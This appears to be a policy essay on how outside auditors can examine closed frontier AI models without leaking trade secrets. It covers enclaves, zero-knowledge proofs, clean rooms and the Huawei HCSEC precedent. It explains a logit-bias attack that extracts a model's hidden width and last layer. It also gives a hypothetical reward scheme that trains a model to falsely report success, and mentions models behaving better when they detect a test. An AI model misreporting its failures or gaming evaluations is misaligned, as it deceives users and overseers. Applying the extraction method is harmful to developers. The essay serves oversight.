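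The auditor does have an advantage before a model's release, when rivals can't yet pay to use it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates what different kinds of access could expose. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and RUSI, a British defence institute, published it with funding from Google. It considers test results a medium risk for helping someone build a similar model, because they show what the new model can do and where the developer is heading. Much of that value disappears once anyone can pay to test the model.

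Raw chains of thought are more sensitive, because paying customers aren't supposed to get them and auditors often need them. They are also becoming harder to obtain by other means. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a similar improvement at Anthropic, where distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens by October 2026. As developers block these other routes, an auditor's copy of the reasoning becomes more valuable to a thief.

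A few thousand transcripts would still be a small number by the standards of these campaigns, but they might have some value. Anthropic's experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, although Anthropic does not say how many fewer. The developer can limit this risk by controlling how many raw transcripts leave its systems, which is far easier with one named auditor than with thousands of fake customers.

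### Measuring a hidden layer from outside

Logits can reveal part of a model's design. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to measure the hidden width (the number of activations each layer passes on for each token) of several OpenAI models. They also copied the last layer of two of those models.

The method works because the last layer turns a short list of activations into a much longer list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If g is the list of activations, W the last layer's table of weights and z the list of logits, then

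z = W · g.

In Meta's early LLaMA models, g has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers and z has 32,000. The logits therefore can't vary freely.

Imagine a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. An outsider who can't see the activations sends three prompts and gets three lists of logits:

- A = (2, 1, 0, 1)
- B = (1, 0, 1, 1)
- C = (7, 2, 3, 5)

C equals 2A + 3B. The first entry is 2×2 + 3×1 = 7, and the other three work the same way. Four unrelated numbers would almost never fit this pattern. They fit here because every list of logits is a mixture of the two columns of W, in amounts set by the model's two activations. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore 2, which is the hidden width. If the width had been 3, C would normally have been independent of A and B, and the fourth list would have been the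 first that was a mixture of the others.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the lists never fit exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how strongly the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply to near zero. On Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough to find the drop.

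OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers added a bonus large enough to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token. They then subtracted the bonus to find the difference between each token's logit and the reference token's. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered the full list of logits for each prompt.

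| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times less when a user can both add bonuses and see log-probabilities, so one defence is to forbid using both together. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the logits, or padding the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

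An auditor with full logits could find the width with a few thousand prompts, without the trick with bonuses. But a rival would gain little from the width or the copied layer. Width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which developers usually keep secret, but a rival couldn't learn from it how to train the model. The copied layer is even less useful. The method recovers it only multiplied by an unknown table of numbers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

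OpenAI's handling of the work suggests it did not consider the width its most valuable secret. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, and OpenAI gave them permission before they extracted the layers. It let them publish the widths of the three older models, which it had retired, and asked them to withhold those of the other two. So a rival's employees learned the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI's knowledge, and OpenAI relied on them to keep it confidential.

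### Activations, gradients and fine-tuning

An auditor who can read activations can find the width without an attack, because it is the length of the list. Counting the lists for one token gives the number of layers. If the auditor can also record the logits, they know both g and z in the equation above and can use ordinary algebra to find the weights of the last layer without the scrambling.

In principle, a rival could go further and use the activations that enter and leave each layer to train a replacement for that layer. This would be easier than imitating the whole model, but for frontier models it is conjecture. It would also require a lot of data. A model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 would produce a million activations for each token. If an auditor recorded them for 3,000 replies of 500 tokens, the file would hold 1.5 trillion numbers and take up about 3 terabytes, comparable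 to Toner's estimate for the weights themselves. A probe that gave each reply one score would produce only 3,000 numbers. How much a rival could learn from an audit that uses activations therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor takes away the activations or only the results.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to read internals as a high risk for model theft, by which they mainly mean copying the weights. Because they put weights and activations in the same category, their rating does not show that activations alone would let anyone copy a model. They rate the same access as a medium risk for helping a rival work out how to build a similar model.

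Gradients can reveal weights directly in simple networks. Suppose one unit in a small network adds 3 × max(0, 2x − y) to the output, where x and y are inputs. While 2x is less than y, the unit is off and contributes nothing to the gradient. Once 2x exceeds y, the unit raises the output by 6 for each increase of 1 in x and lowers it by 3 for each increase of 1 in y. Someone who sees the gradient jump by (6, −3) as the input crosses that boundary can build a unit that behaves identically. As Carlini and colleagues recount, researchers showed in 2019 that access to gradients is enough to copy a two-layer network almost exactly.

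Nobody knew how to extend these attacks to production language models when Carlini and colleagues wrote. Language models take in words, which can't be adjusted smoothly, and they have more complicated parts and vastly more weights. An auditor with exact gradients would avoid some obstacles, such as the limited precision of public interfaces, but not those posed by the model's size and structure. The developer can also choose which gradients to provide. Gradients for every weight reveal the size and shape of every layer, but an auditor looking for inputs that break a model's safety training needs only the gradients for the input.

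Letting auditors fine-tune a model creates a greater risk of misuse than of helping a competitor. Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn what harm it can do, how to get around its safeguards and where the filters fail. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter internals the riskiest kind of access, mainly because someone could tamper with the model, remove its safeguards or put it to harmful use. They don't list helping a rival work out how to build a similar model among the risks. A developer may have good reason to refuse unrestricted fine-tuning, but preventing misuse is a stronger reason than protecting trade secrets.

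### Methods an auditor can't forget

Training code and data are much more useful to a competitor than most internals, because they show how to make the next model rather than how one finished model works. The code contains the order of the training stages, the settings and the rewards. The data may include examples that experts wrote by hand and rankings of one answer against another, which a rival could use immediately. Hurel and colleagues rate how much different kinds of access would help someone build a similar model, and access to training data gets their highest rating. They describe training methods and data pipelines as the blueprint.

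Conversations with staff can reveal the same things in a few words. An engineer might explain that one stage works better when it follows another, or that the company spent months on a method before giving it up. A rival that learned of the failure could avoid spending months on the same method. The developer can count the transcripts an auditor downloads, but it can't monitor what the auditor remembers from a conversation.

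This makes know-how the hardest of the three losses to prevent, particularly when an auditor serves several developers. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the auditor to repeat what one developer said, but the auditor will still remember it while working for the next. Suppose an auditor learns at one company that changing the order of two training stages made its model less deceptive, then finds a deceptive model at a second company that was trained in the old order. Any useful advice would reveal the first company's discovery, and even a pointed question about the order of the stages might reveal it. The public would probably benefit if the discovery spread, but the first company paid for the research that produced it.

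Developers already face similar leaks. Researchers change employers, and they know much more about how to train a model than most auditors will. Developers also share suppliers, such as Mercor, which provides training data to several leading American AI companies. Auditors add another connection between rivals, and an unusual one if the same few people examine every frontier model. Accounting firms that audit competing companies face the same problem.

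How much a developer is harmed when a rival learns its methods depends on how quickly that knowledge goes out of date. A training method that a rival would discover within weeks is hardly worth protecting from an auditor, while one that gives a company a year's lead may be its most valuable secret. Outsiders can't easily tell how long a lead a method gives, and the developer has an interest in saying that all its methods give it a long lead.

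### When evidence of a risk is also a trade secret

Toner argues that the information the public most needs overlaps very little with what rivals want. Her list of what the public needs includes safety test results, the goals a developer trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and how far it uses AI to automate its own research. Trade secrets, by contrast, mostly concern how the developer builds its models. She recommends that auditors examine the more sensitive material on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

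This describes well what an auditor needs to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it works less well when the auditor wants to know why. A hypothetical developer might use rewards to train a model to write software. The model earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests, and up to 0.5 points for how clear and confident a second model rates its written report. When a program fails, an honest report sounds hesitant and earns 0.1, while a false report of success earns 0.5, so training will push the model towards lying about its failures.

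To establish this, the auditor has to see the points, the second model's instructions and some of the reports it scored. A rival would like to see the same things, because they would also help it build a good programming model. Without them, the auditor could still show that the model lies about failed programs, but couldn't tell whether the developer had removed the cause or merely trained the model to pass the test that exposed it.

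The auditor could keep the recipe confidential and publish only the conclusion that the training rewarded false reports of success more than honest reports of failure. This would tell customers and regulators what went wrong, but it would also tell rivals that the developer rewards written reports. Toner's warning that a secret can fit in one sentence applies to audit findings too. The more the auditor leaves out to protect such secrets, the more readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

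Other safety evidence can also be useful to rivals. An auditor could use a list of what a developer removed from its training data to check whether it tried to keep out instructions for making weapons, but a rival could use the same list to learn how the developer selects data. Toner wants developers to share figures on how much research they have handed over to AI. The public could use these figures to judge how close a company is to a dangerous feedback loop, and rivals could use them to judge how fast it is moving. In these cases, who sees the evidence matters more than whether it counts as a trade secret.

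### Leaks on record

Thieves have taken AI secrets from developers and their suppliers. Toner describes an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and stole details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage over confidential files he took while working there, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier to AI developers. These cases show that the secrets are worth stealing, but the thieves got them through a break-in, an employee and a supplier, not through an audit.

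The closest case to a leak through an audit began in February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues treat this as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a strong argument against sending outsiders a copy of the weights, but it is little evidence of the risk from an auditor who studies a model on the developer's own machines.

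None of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues collect is a leak through an auditor of a closed model, and they acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues consider it unlikely that outside evaluators would leak proprietary information. But a short list of known leaks is weak reassurance, because companies disclose few incidents and few auditors have had access that would let them leak much. A leak of know-how might also go unnoticed, since a rival that adopts the same training method may have heard of it from an auditor, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out independently.

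Developers therefore have the most reason to fear losing weights and large collections of raw reasoning. People have leaked or harvested both, though not through audits. The fear that a rival could use activations and gradients to copy a frontier model is mostly theoretical. Know-how could plausibly spread through auditors, but this is very hard to measure. Developers can't prove the danger, but it is plausible enough that they can't be expected to ignore it.

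Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues include among the security risks of deeper access the damage to a developer's reputation if its model's worrying behaviour became public. This harms the company, but not in the way losing a trade secret does. A competitor can't build a better model from the news that another company's model threatens its users. It can only win over customers who leave because they have learned something they would have wanted to know. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything the auditor sees suppresses this kind of finding along with the training recipe.

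Training data raises a similar problem. Computer Weekly notes that the American developers complaining about distillation are widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. A developer that refuses to show an auditor its training data may be protecting a carefully chosen dataset from rivals, or protecting itself from the people whose work is in it. An outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone. Toner warns Congress against accepting intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. She adds that spies can already reach the company systems that hold these secrets, so the relevant question is how much danger an auditor adds.

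## Can internals be examined without being taken away?

The risk an auditor adds depends on where the analysis runs and what leaves the machine afterwards. Suppose an auditor wants to build a lie detector for a closed model and has written 3,000 prompts, each meant to produce either an honest reply or a lie. Someone has to run the prompts through the model, record a hidden layer's activations for each reply, and train and test a probe on the activations.

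If the layer has 10,000 activations and the auditor averages them over each reply, the recording takes about 60 megabytes, while the probe's scores take about 6 kilobytes. The auditor may need only the AUROC, a single number. A developer can therefore keep almost all of the data and still let the auditor learn whether the probe works.

### A menu of analyses

With structured access, the developer keeps the weights and offers a limited set of analyses through a controlled interface. For example, to train a probe that detects lies, the auditor sends prompts, labels the ones meant to produce lies, and picks a layer. The developer's servers record the activations, train the probe and return a score for each reply. The developer sees everything the auditor sends. Structured access needs no new technology, and the main work is building the interface.

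Even a short menu can leak more than the developer intended. A simple probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations. If the interface lets auditors supply their own weights, an auditor can set the first weight to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes the score equal to the first activation. With 10,000 such probes, one for each activation, the auditor could read the whole layer. The developer can prevent this by limiting the number of probes, adding noise to the scores or returning only the AUROC. Hurel and colleagues recommend interfaces that do only what the agreed evaluation needs.

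A fixed menu of functions is a problem for auditors because they can rarely plan an entire investigation in advance. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained detected one kind of lie almost perfectly but often missed others. An auditor with that result would want to know what the probe had learned, and might suppress the activations it relied on or compare it with a probe on another layer. If the menu lacked those options, the auditor would have to ask the developer to add them, which takes time and shows the developer what the auditor suspects. Designing a better menu in advance is also hard. A 2023 study by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, quoted by Hurel and colleagues, found little clarity about which functions researchers would find most useful.

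### Sending the code to the model

With remote execution, the auditor writes the analysis and sends it to the machine that holds the model. NNsight, a free Python library, does this for open-weight models on the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service. A researcher's program might multiply the activations at layer 40 by a set of weights and save the result. The Fabric's server runs these steps during the model's own computation and sends back only what the program marked for saving. The program can also change the activations and let the model continue, which an auditor would need to do to find out whether a model behaved better because it recognised a test. Researchers share one running copy of each model, so they don't need their own hardware. The Fabric has hosted models as large as the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

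The Fabric has no trade secrets to protect, because anyone can download its models. A developer with a closed model would have to limit what a program can save. A limit on size is a strong defence against theft of the weights. If each audit could take out only 6 kilobytes, an auditor disguising stolen weights as probe scores would need more than 160 million audits to remove one terabyte. But the limit would not protect the model's architecture, which can be described in less than 6 kilobytes.

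The developer will therefore want to read the code before running it. In 2023, the privacy researcher Andrew Trask and others proposed an interface that could run many kinds of audit and required the model's owner to see and approve all of the auditor's code. This protects the developer but also shows it how the auditor plans to detect lying in the model's outputs.

### Auditors have secrets too

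Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure access protect only the developer. They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

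P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. In the lie-detector audit, the auditor needs the activations, which the developer wants to keep. The developer wants to check that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way is to read the prompts, which the auditor wants to keep.

A developer that has seen the tests can train its model to pass them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised official emissions tests from steering position, speed and air pressure, and ran cleanly only during them. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect one. A developer that had the lie detector's prompts and probe could train the model until the probe stopped reacting, and the model might still lie.

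Leaks can also happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. The ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of its puzzles and kept the fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

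The case for letting the developer watch is that it could help the auditors. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide most of that help by giving auditors more access and information, and that auditors may sometimes have to rediscover what the developer knows to stay independent. Their reply is convincing for the final test of a lie detector, where the result would be spoiled if the developer knew the prompts. It is less convincing for the weeks of work before that, when an auditor may just need to know which layer to look at.

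### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificates. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets people check remotely which program is running before they send it their data.

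For the lie detector, the developer would upload the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor would upload the prompts and the probe code. Both would check the attestation and approve the program. The enclave would then record the activations, train and test the probe, send out the AUROC and shut down. Neither side would see the other's files, and nobody would see the activations.

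Each side may also want to hide part of its code. The design by Trask and colleagues allows this if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, for instance, but not opening a network connection. Auditors can't see the model they are writing code for, so they practise on a mock version that the developer provides.

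OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, tried a small version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's own model. The test data was five rows of a public biology dataset. Because the model and data were already public, neither side risked exposing confidential information, and the evaluators could see the model's architecture.

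The trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 involved real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, on prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

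The evaluators' protection from Google depended partly on trusting Google. An enclave guards against a cloud provider only if the provider can't get the chip's manufacturer to help it cheat. In this trial, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its source code to check that it matched what was running. Google's own code for running the model was too difficult to rewrite with listed functions, so nobody outside could check all of it. AVERI knew about that gap and went ahead. The report openly describes these limits, although half of its authors work at Google.

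The evaluators also studied only the model's replies. A test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has come closest to the lie-detector audit. It used GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the model ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips inside an enclave, while a tool from the British institute copied out activations as each layer finished. Their company, Tinfoil, provided the enclave, so it benefits from a good result. But the test shows that size alone no longer prevents reading a model's activations in an enclave.

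### What enclaves cost

Enclaves were very slow when they could run only on ordinary processors. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reported that safety benchmarks run this way were 100 times slower than on graphics chips and cost 21.7 times as much. Nvidia's recent graphics chips can run protected computations themselves, which has removed most of the delay. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the enclave slowed a Qwen model by less than 1%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures for Meta's Llama models. The GLM-5.1 figures come from Pour Demain's test.

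| Task | Model | Extra time due to the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to long inputs | Qwen, 32 billion weights | Under 1% |
| Ordinary replies | Llama, 8 billion weights | Under 7% |
| Ordinary replies | Llama, 70 billion weights | Almost none |
| Ordinary replies | GLM-5.1, 744 billion weights | 6.7% |
| Replies with activations recorded | GLM-5.1, 744 billion weights | 33.4% |

Recording activations takes longer because the processor must send more instructions to the graphics chip. Generating each token takes hundreds of operations. Normally the graphics chip stores the whole sequence and replays it on a single instruction, but the recording tool has to run between layers, so the processor must send the instructions one at a time. In an enclave, each instruction also crosses an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this by turning off the replay without recording anything,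 which produced nearly all of the extra delay.

The percentages don't include the delay caused by recording itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma timed a task on another model that normally took 0.445 seconds. It took 1.567 seconds with recording and 2.168 seconds with recording in an enclave, which is almost five times as long as normal. Most of the delay came from recording, and it would be unacceptable to a company serving millions of users but would hardly matter to an auditor with 3,000 prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could avoid part of the delay by slowing only the layers it reads.

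Staff time is now a larger expense than hardware. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review delayed their trial more than the hardware did, though they don't say how many hours these took. OpenMined is also working with the US standards agency NIST on evaluations that protect both sides, which may lead to voluntary standards. If auditors and developers could reuse the same contracts and approved code, each new audit would need less negotiation.

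### Where enclaves can fail

An enclave is only as safe as its software. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclaves that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages without reading them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that broke the promised privacy, all of which Meta fixed. It is encouraging that the audit came before the launch, but the flaws were in a system that a large company had built specifically to keep itself out.

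The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says that confidential computing has vulnerabilities and lacks security certification, but still adds a significant extra layer of defence. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trend is towards faster enclaves that give up resistance to physical attacks. This matters more for the auditor than for the developer, because if the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, the people with most reason to read the auditor's prompts can open the machine. Auditors would be safer if the enclave were hosted by a cloud company with no stake in the model.

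An enclave also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that an insecure backup elsewhere could make that protection useless.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. When the auditor sends the prompts, the developer runs the model, trains the probe and returns the AUROC with a proof. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the proof shows that every step agrees with the committed weights. The auditor can check the proof without special hardware and without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

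This would stop a developer from forging activations or secretly running a better-behaved model, but it would not hide the tests from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues note that two 2024 proposals to audit models with zero-knowledge proofs both let the model's owner see the whole audit.

Proofs are also far slower than enclaves. The 2024 system zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the activations for 3,000 replies would take about a month, even for a model less than a fiftieth the size of GLM-5.1. An auditor could save time by waiting until the developer had returned all the results, then choosing a few replies at random and asking for proofs of only those. If the developer had forged a tenth of the results, 30 random checks would catch at least one forgery about 96% of the time.

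### Is it the model people use?

Even a thorough auditor can examine the wrong model, because a developer might supply a cautious version for the audit and sell one that complies with more requests. Enclaves and proofs can both establish which weights the auditor tested, but not which weights the developer serves to the public.

For that, the public service would have to provide the same evidence. *Attestable Audits* suggests running it in an enclave too, so that users could check that a reply came from the audited model. WhatsApp's summaries show that a company can offer an AI service this way, and the small delays in the table suggest that the slowdown need not prevent it. But developers update their models often, and even a tiny update changes the hash, so someone would have to decide which changes require a new audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could start by giving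 each version a meaningless identification number. This would make accidental mix-ups easier to spot, though a dishonest developer could give two models the same number.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The highest requires continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to mislead the auditor.

These methods also cannot hide a test from the model itself. An enclave keeps the prompts from the developer's staff, but the model still processes them, and it may behave better if it detects a test. The auditor can look for signs of this in the activations if the approved program allows it.

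### Working in the developer's building

Auditors who need to explore a model's internals can work in a clean room on the developer's premises, where they use the developer's machines, which have no outside connection, and take no files away. McCann-Sayles and Verma also use the term "clean room" for their enclave, which nobody physically enters. For the lie detector, the auditors would bring their prompts, record any activations they wanted and try a new analysis whenever an old one failed. The developer could log every command and so learn the prompts and the method. Only a written report would leave the room, after the developer had checked it for trade secrets.

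This suits open-ended work better than any of the remote arrangements, and encryption doesn't slow the computation, but it takes more of people's time. Charnock and colleagues recommend more than 20 business days for white-box access, so a team of three would spend a combined total of over 60 working days in the building, with the developer's staff supervising and answering questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and technical systems that can handle many audits.

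The auditors will also remember what they saw. Developers can reduce this risk with a clean team, whose members don't work for rival developers during the audit or for an agreed time afterwards. Members share only the agreed conclusions with colleagues who do work for rivals. Clean teams are hard to staff when few people can interpret a frontier model, because every expert on one developer's team is unavailable to the others. Members will also still remember good ideas when the agreed time ends, so a clean team works best for secrets that soon go out of date.

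An auditor could combine the arrangements by developing the probe on an open-weight model, testing it on the closed model in an enclave, and asking to work on site only if the result needed explaining. The developer would then expose its methods to people only when there was already evidence of a problem. The final test could use prompts the developer had never seen.

### Matching safeguards to risks

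Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to which kinds of access need which protections. They rate each kind against eight dangers: stealing the model, learning enough to build a similar one, tampering with it, getting round its safeguards, using it to do harm, leaking information by accident, stealing an auditor's login, and leaving an account open after the audit ends. A high rating means the danger would be much harder to bring about without this access, medium means the access helps, and low means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means they saw no relevant risk.

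| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Evading safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Open account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies and logits | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
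| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and want to revise them as evidence comes in. The ratings cover what an auditor can reach but not how the auditor reaches it. An auditor who downloads a model's activations and one who receives a single AUROC from an enclave both count as reading internals, yet the second could hardly steal anything. A developer that used the table to justify refusing all access to internals would be ignoring the safeguards the same report recommends.

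Those safeguards combine technology, procedure and contract. Hurel and colleagues recommend guarding against theft with enclaves, security checks on staff, and machines that can't export files. They suggest protecting training methods by telling auditors only what they need to know and forbidding them to collect the model's replies for distillation. Much of the rest is ordinary security, such as hardware keys and logins that expire automatically, which can matter as much as cryptography. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from the chatbot company Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data from Salesforce. Similarly, an enclave would not stop an attacker who logged in as the auditor and requested the results.

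Some of the recommended safeguards conflict with mutual privacy. Hurel and colleagues want logs of each session and reviews of the auditor's queries, and for some risks they make the developer responsible for the review. That review would show the developer the prompts the auditor needs to hide. The table covers harm to the developer and the public but has no column for harm to the audit.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest one remedy: a neutral intermediary that can see everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. It could confirm to the developer that the auditor had stayed within the agreed limits, and to the auditor that the developer had supplied the right model. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. It would also need staff who could tell a legitimate interpretability experiment from an attempt to steal the model,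 and those staff would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

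## What happened when other industries opened trade secrets to inspectors?

In November 2010, Britain set up something close to such an intermediary, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It inspects the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004 when it won a large contract with BT, and the government wanted to know whether its products put national security at risk. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have dealt with parts of the same problem for longer.

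### Huawei's code in Banbury

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. In 2013 a parliamentary committee called this a "self-policing arrangement", according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The committee wanted employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to do the work. The National Security Adviser disagreed. His review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), concluded that only Huawei employees could be sure of complete access to the company's equipment, code and engineers. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone else.

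The government relied on vetting and appointments instead. GCHQ sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Clearance typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they received it. After the review, GCHQ also led the selection of senior staff. When the centre needed a new director, a GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, which included a Huawei executive, and Huawei's headquarters ratified the choice.

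Huawei's source code stayed in a building that both the company and the government had approved. When the centre moved in 2018, government security teams checked the new premises, and Huawei's headquarters accredited the site to hold all the company's source code. Staff could do their core work only there. This resembles the clean rooms that auditors could use at AI developers, except that the inspectors were based there permanently.

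From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei and telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but the chair had the final say. Members had to keep what they learned confidential, and telephone company representatives had to leave discussions in which their employers had a commercial interest.

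The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The first check found that Huawei's British managers had been setting the inspectors' annual bonuses and telling the centre only afterwards, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. The board rated this a low risk and had the centre's own managers review the bonuses in future. That rating seems too low, since inspectors have a reason to go easy on a company that sets their bonuses.

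### What the inspectors found

The centre's work grew much faster than its staff. In the table, a product evaluation covers one piece of equipment on its own, and a network evaluation covers products as a telephone company uses them.

| Year | Staff | Product evaluations | Network evaluations | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance |
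| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 (pandemic) | 39 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in product quality |

Huawei paid the inspectors, but they still reported faults. They told telephone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). In the software for one mobile base station, they found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in four different versions. The next release had only six complete copies but still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known attacks, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone who checked only the names would have missed the danger. Officials blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible for the defects.

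The best evidence of the inspectors' independence comes from 2019, when they temporarily withheld details of a flaw from Huawei, their employer. They normally reported flaws to the government, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. But this flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) says that Huawei received the full details late so that Britain could assess and reduce the danger first.

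For years the centre could not confirm that it had read the right code. Programmers write source code, which other software builds into the binary file that the equipment runs. If the same source code always produces an equivalent binary, an inspector can build one and compare it with the file in use. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this, because its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. This was a main reason the board offered only limited assurance. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds to their source code, but each match took a special project.

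An AI auditor would have an easier comparison to make, because a model's weights are a finished file with no build process to reproduce.

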